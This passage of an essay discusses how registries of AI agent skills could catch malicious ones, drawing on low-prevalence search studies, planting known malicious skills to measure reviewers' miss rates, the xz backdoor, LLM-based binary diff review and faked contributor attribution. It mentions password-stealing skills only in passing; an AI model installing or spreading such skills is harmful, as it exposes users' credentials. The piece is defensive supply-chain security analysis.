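A registry could also slip known malicious skills into its reviewers' queue. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on students searching for a letter T among Ls. When the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a T and then pointed it out, the students found more of the rare real targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. Airports already do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

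The benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. When students searched for two letters but only one was ever planted, they got no better at finding the other. Planting skills that steal passwords might therefore not help reviewers notice a false web address. The registry could still use the planted skills to measure its reviewers' false negative rate, which the studies of skill reviewers could not do.

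Other remedies have worked poorly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that one research team tried, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts in which targets were common and searchers got feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues report that adding a second reader reduced the prevalence effect in one study and did not change it in another. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases was no better than having two people read each scan.

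*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) proposes that several people review each software component, backed by provenance checks and sandbox tests, and argues that this would have made the xz attack much harder. The proposal is sensible but has no measured detection rate. Several people reading only the xz repository would still have missed the part of the attack that existed only in the download.

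Comparing the download with the repository would have exposed that part, and a program can find the differences for a person to judge. AI can help when only compiled versions are available. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 compared a compiled version of xz from before the attack with one that contained the backdoor, and classified the changes as malicious. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, classified them as harmless when working from its own summaries. The attack had been public for over a year by then, so GPT-5 may have recognised it from its training data.

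Reviewers also rely on a contributor's record, which an attacker can fake. *Attributing open source contributions is critical but difficult* found 573,043 email addresses in the histories of important GitHub projects that an attacker could claim to take credit for someone else's work. Signing each change would make this harder, but 95.4% of the users in the study had never done so. Signatures would not have exposed Jia Tan, who had earned the trust of the project's maintainers with real patches.
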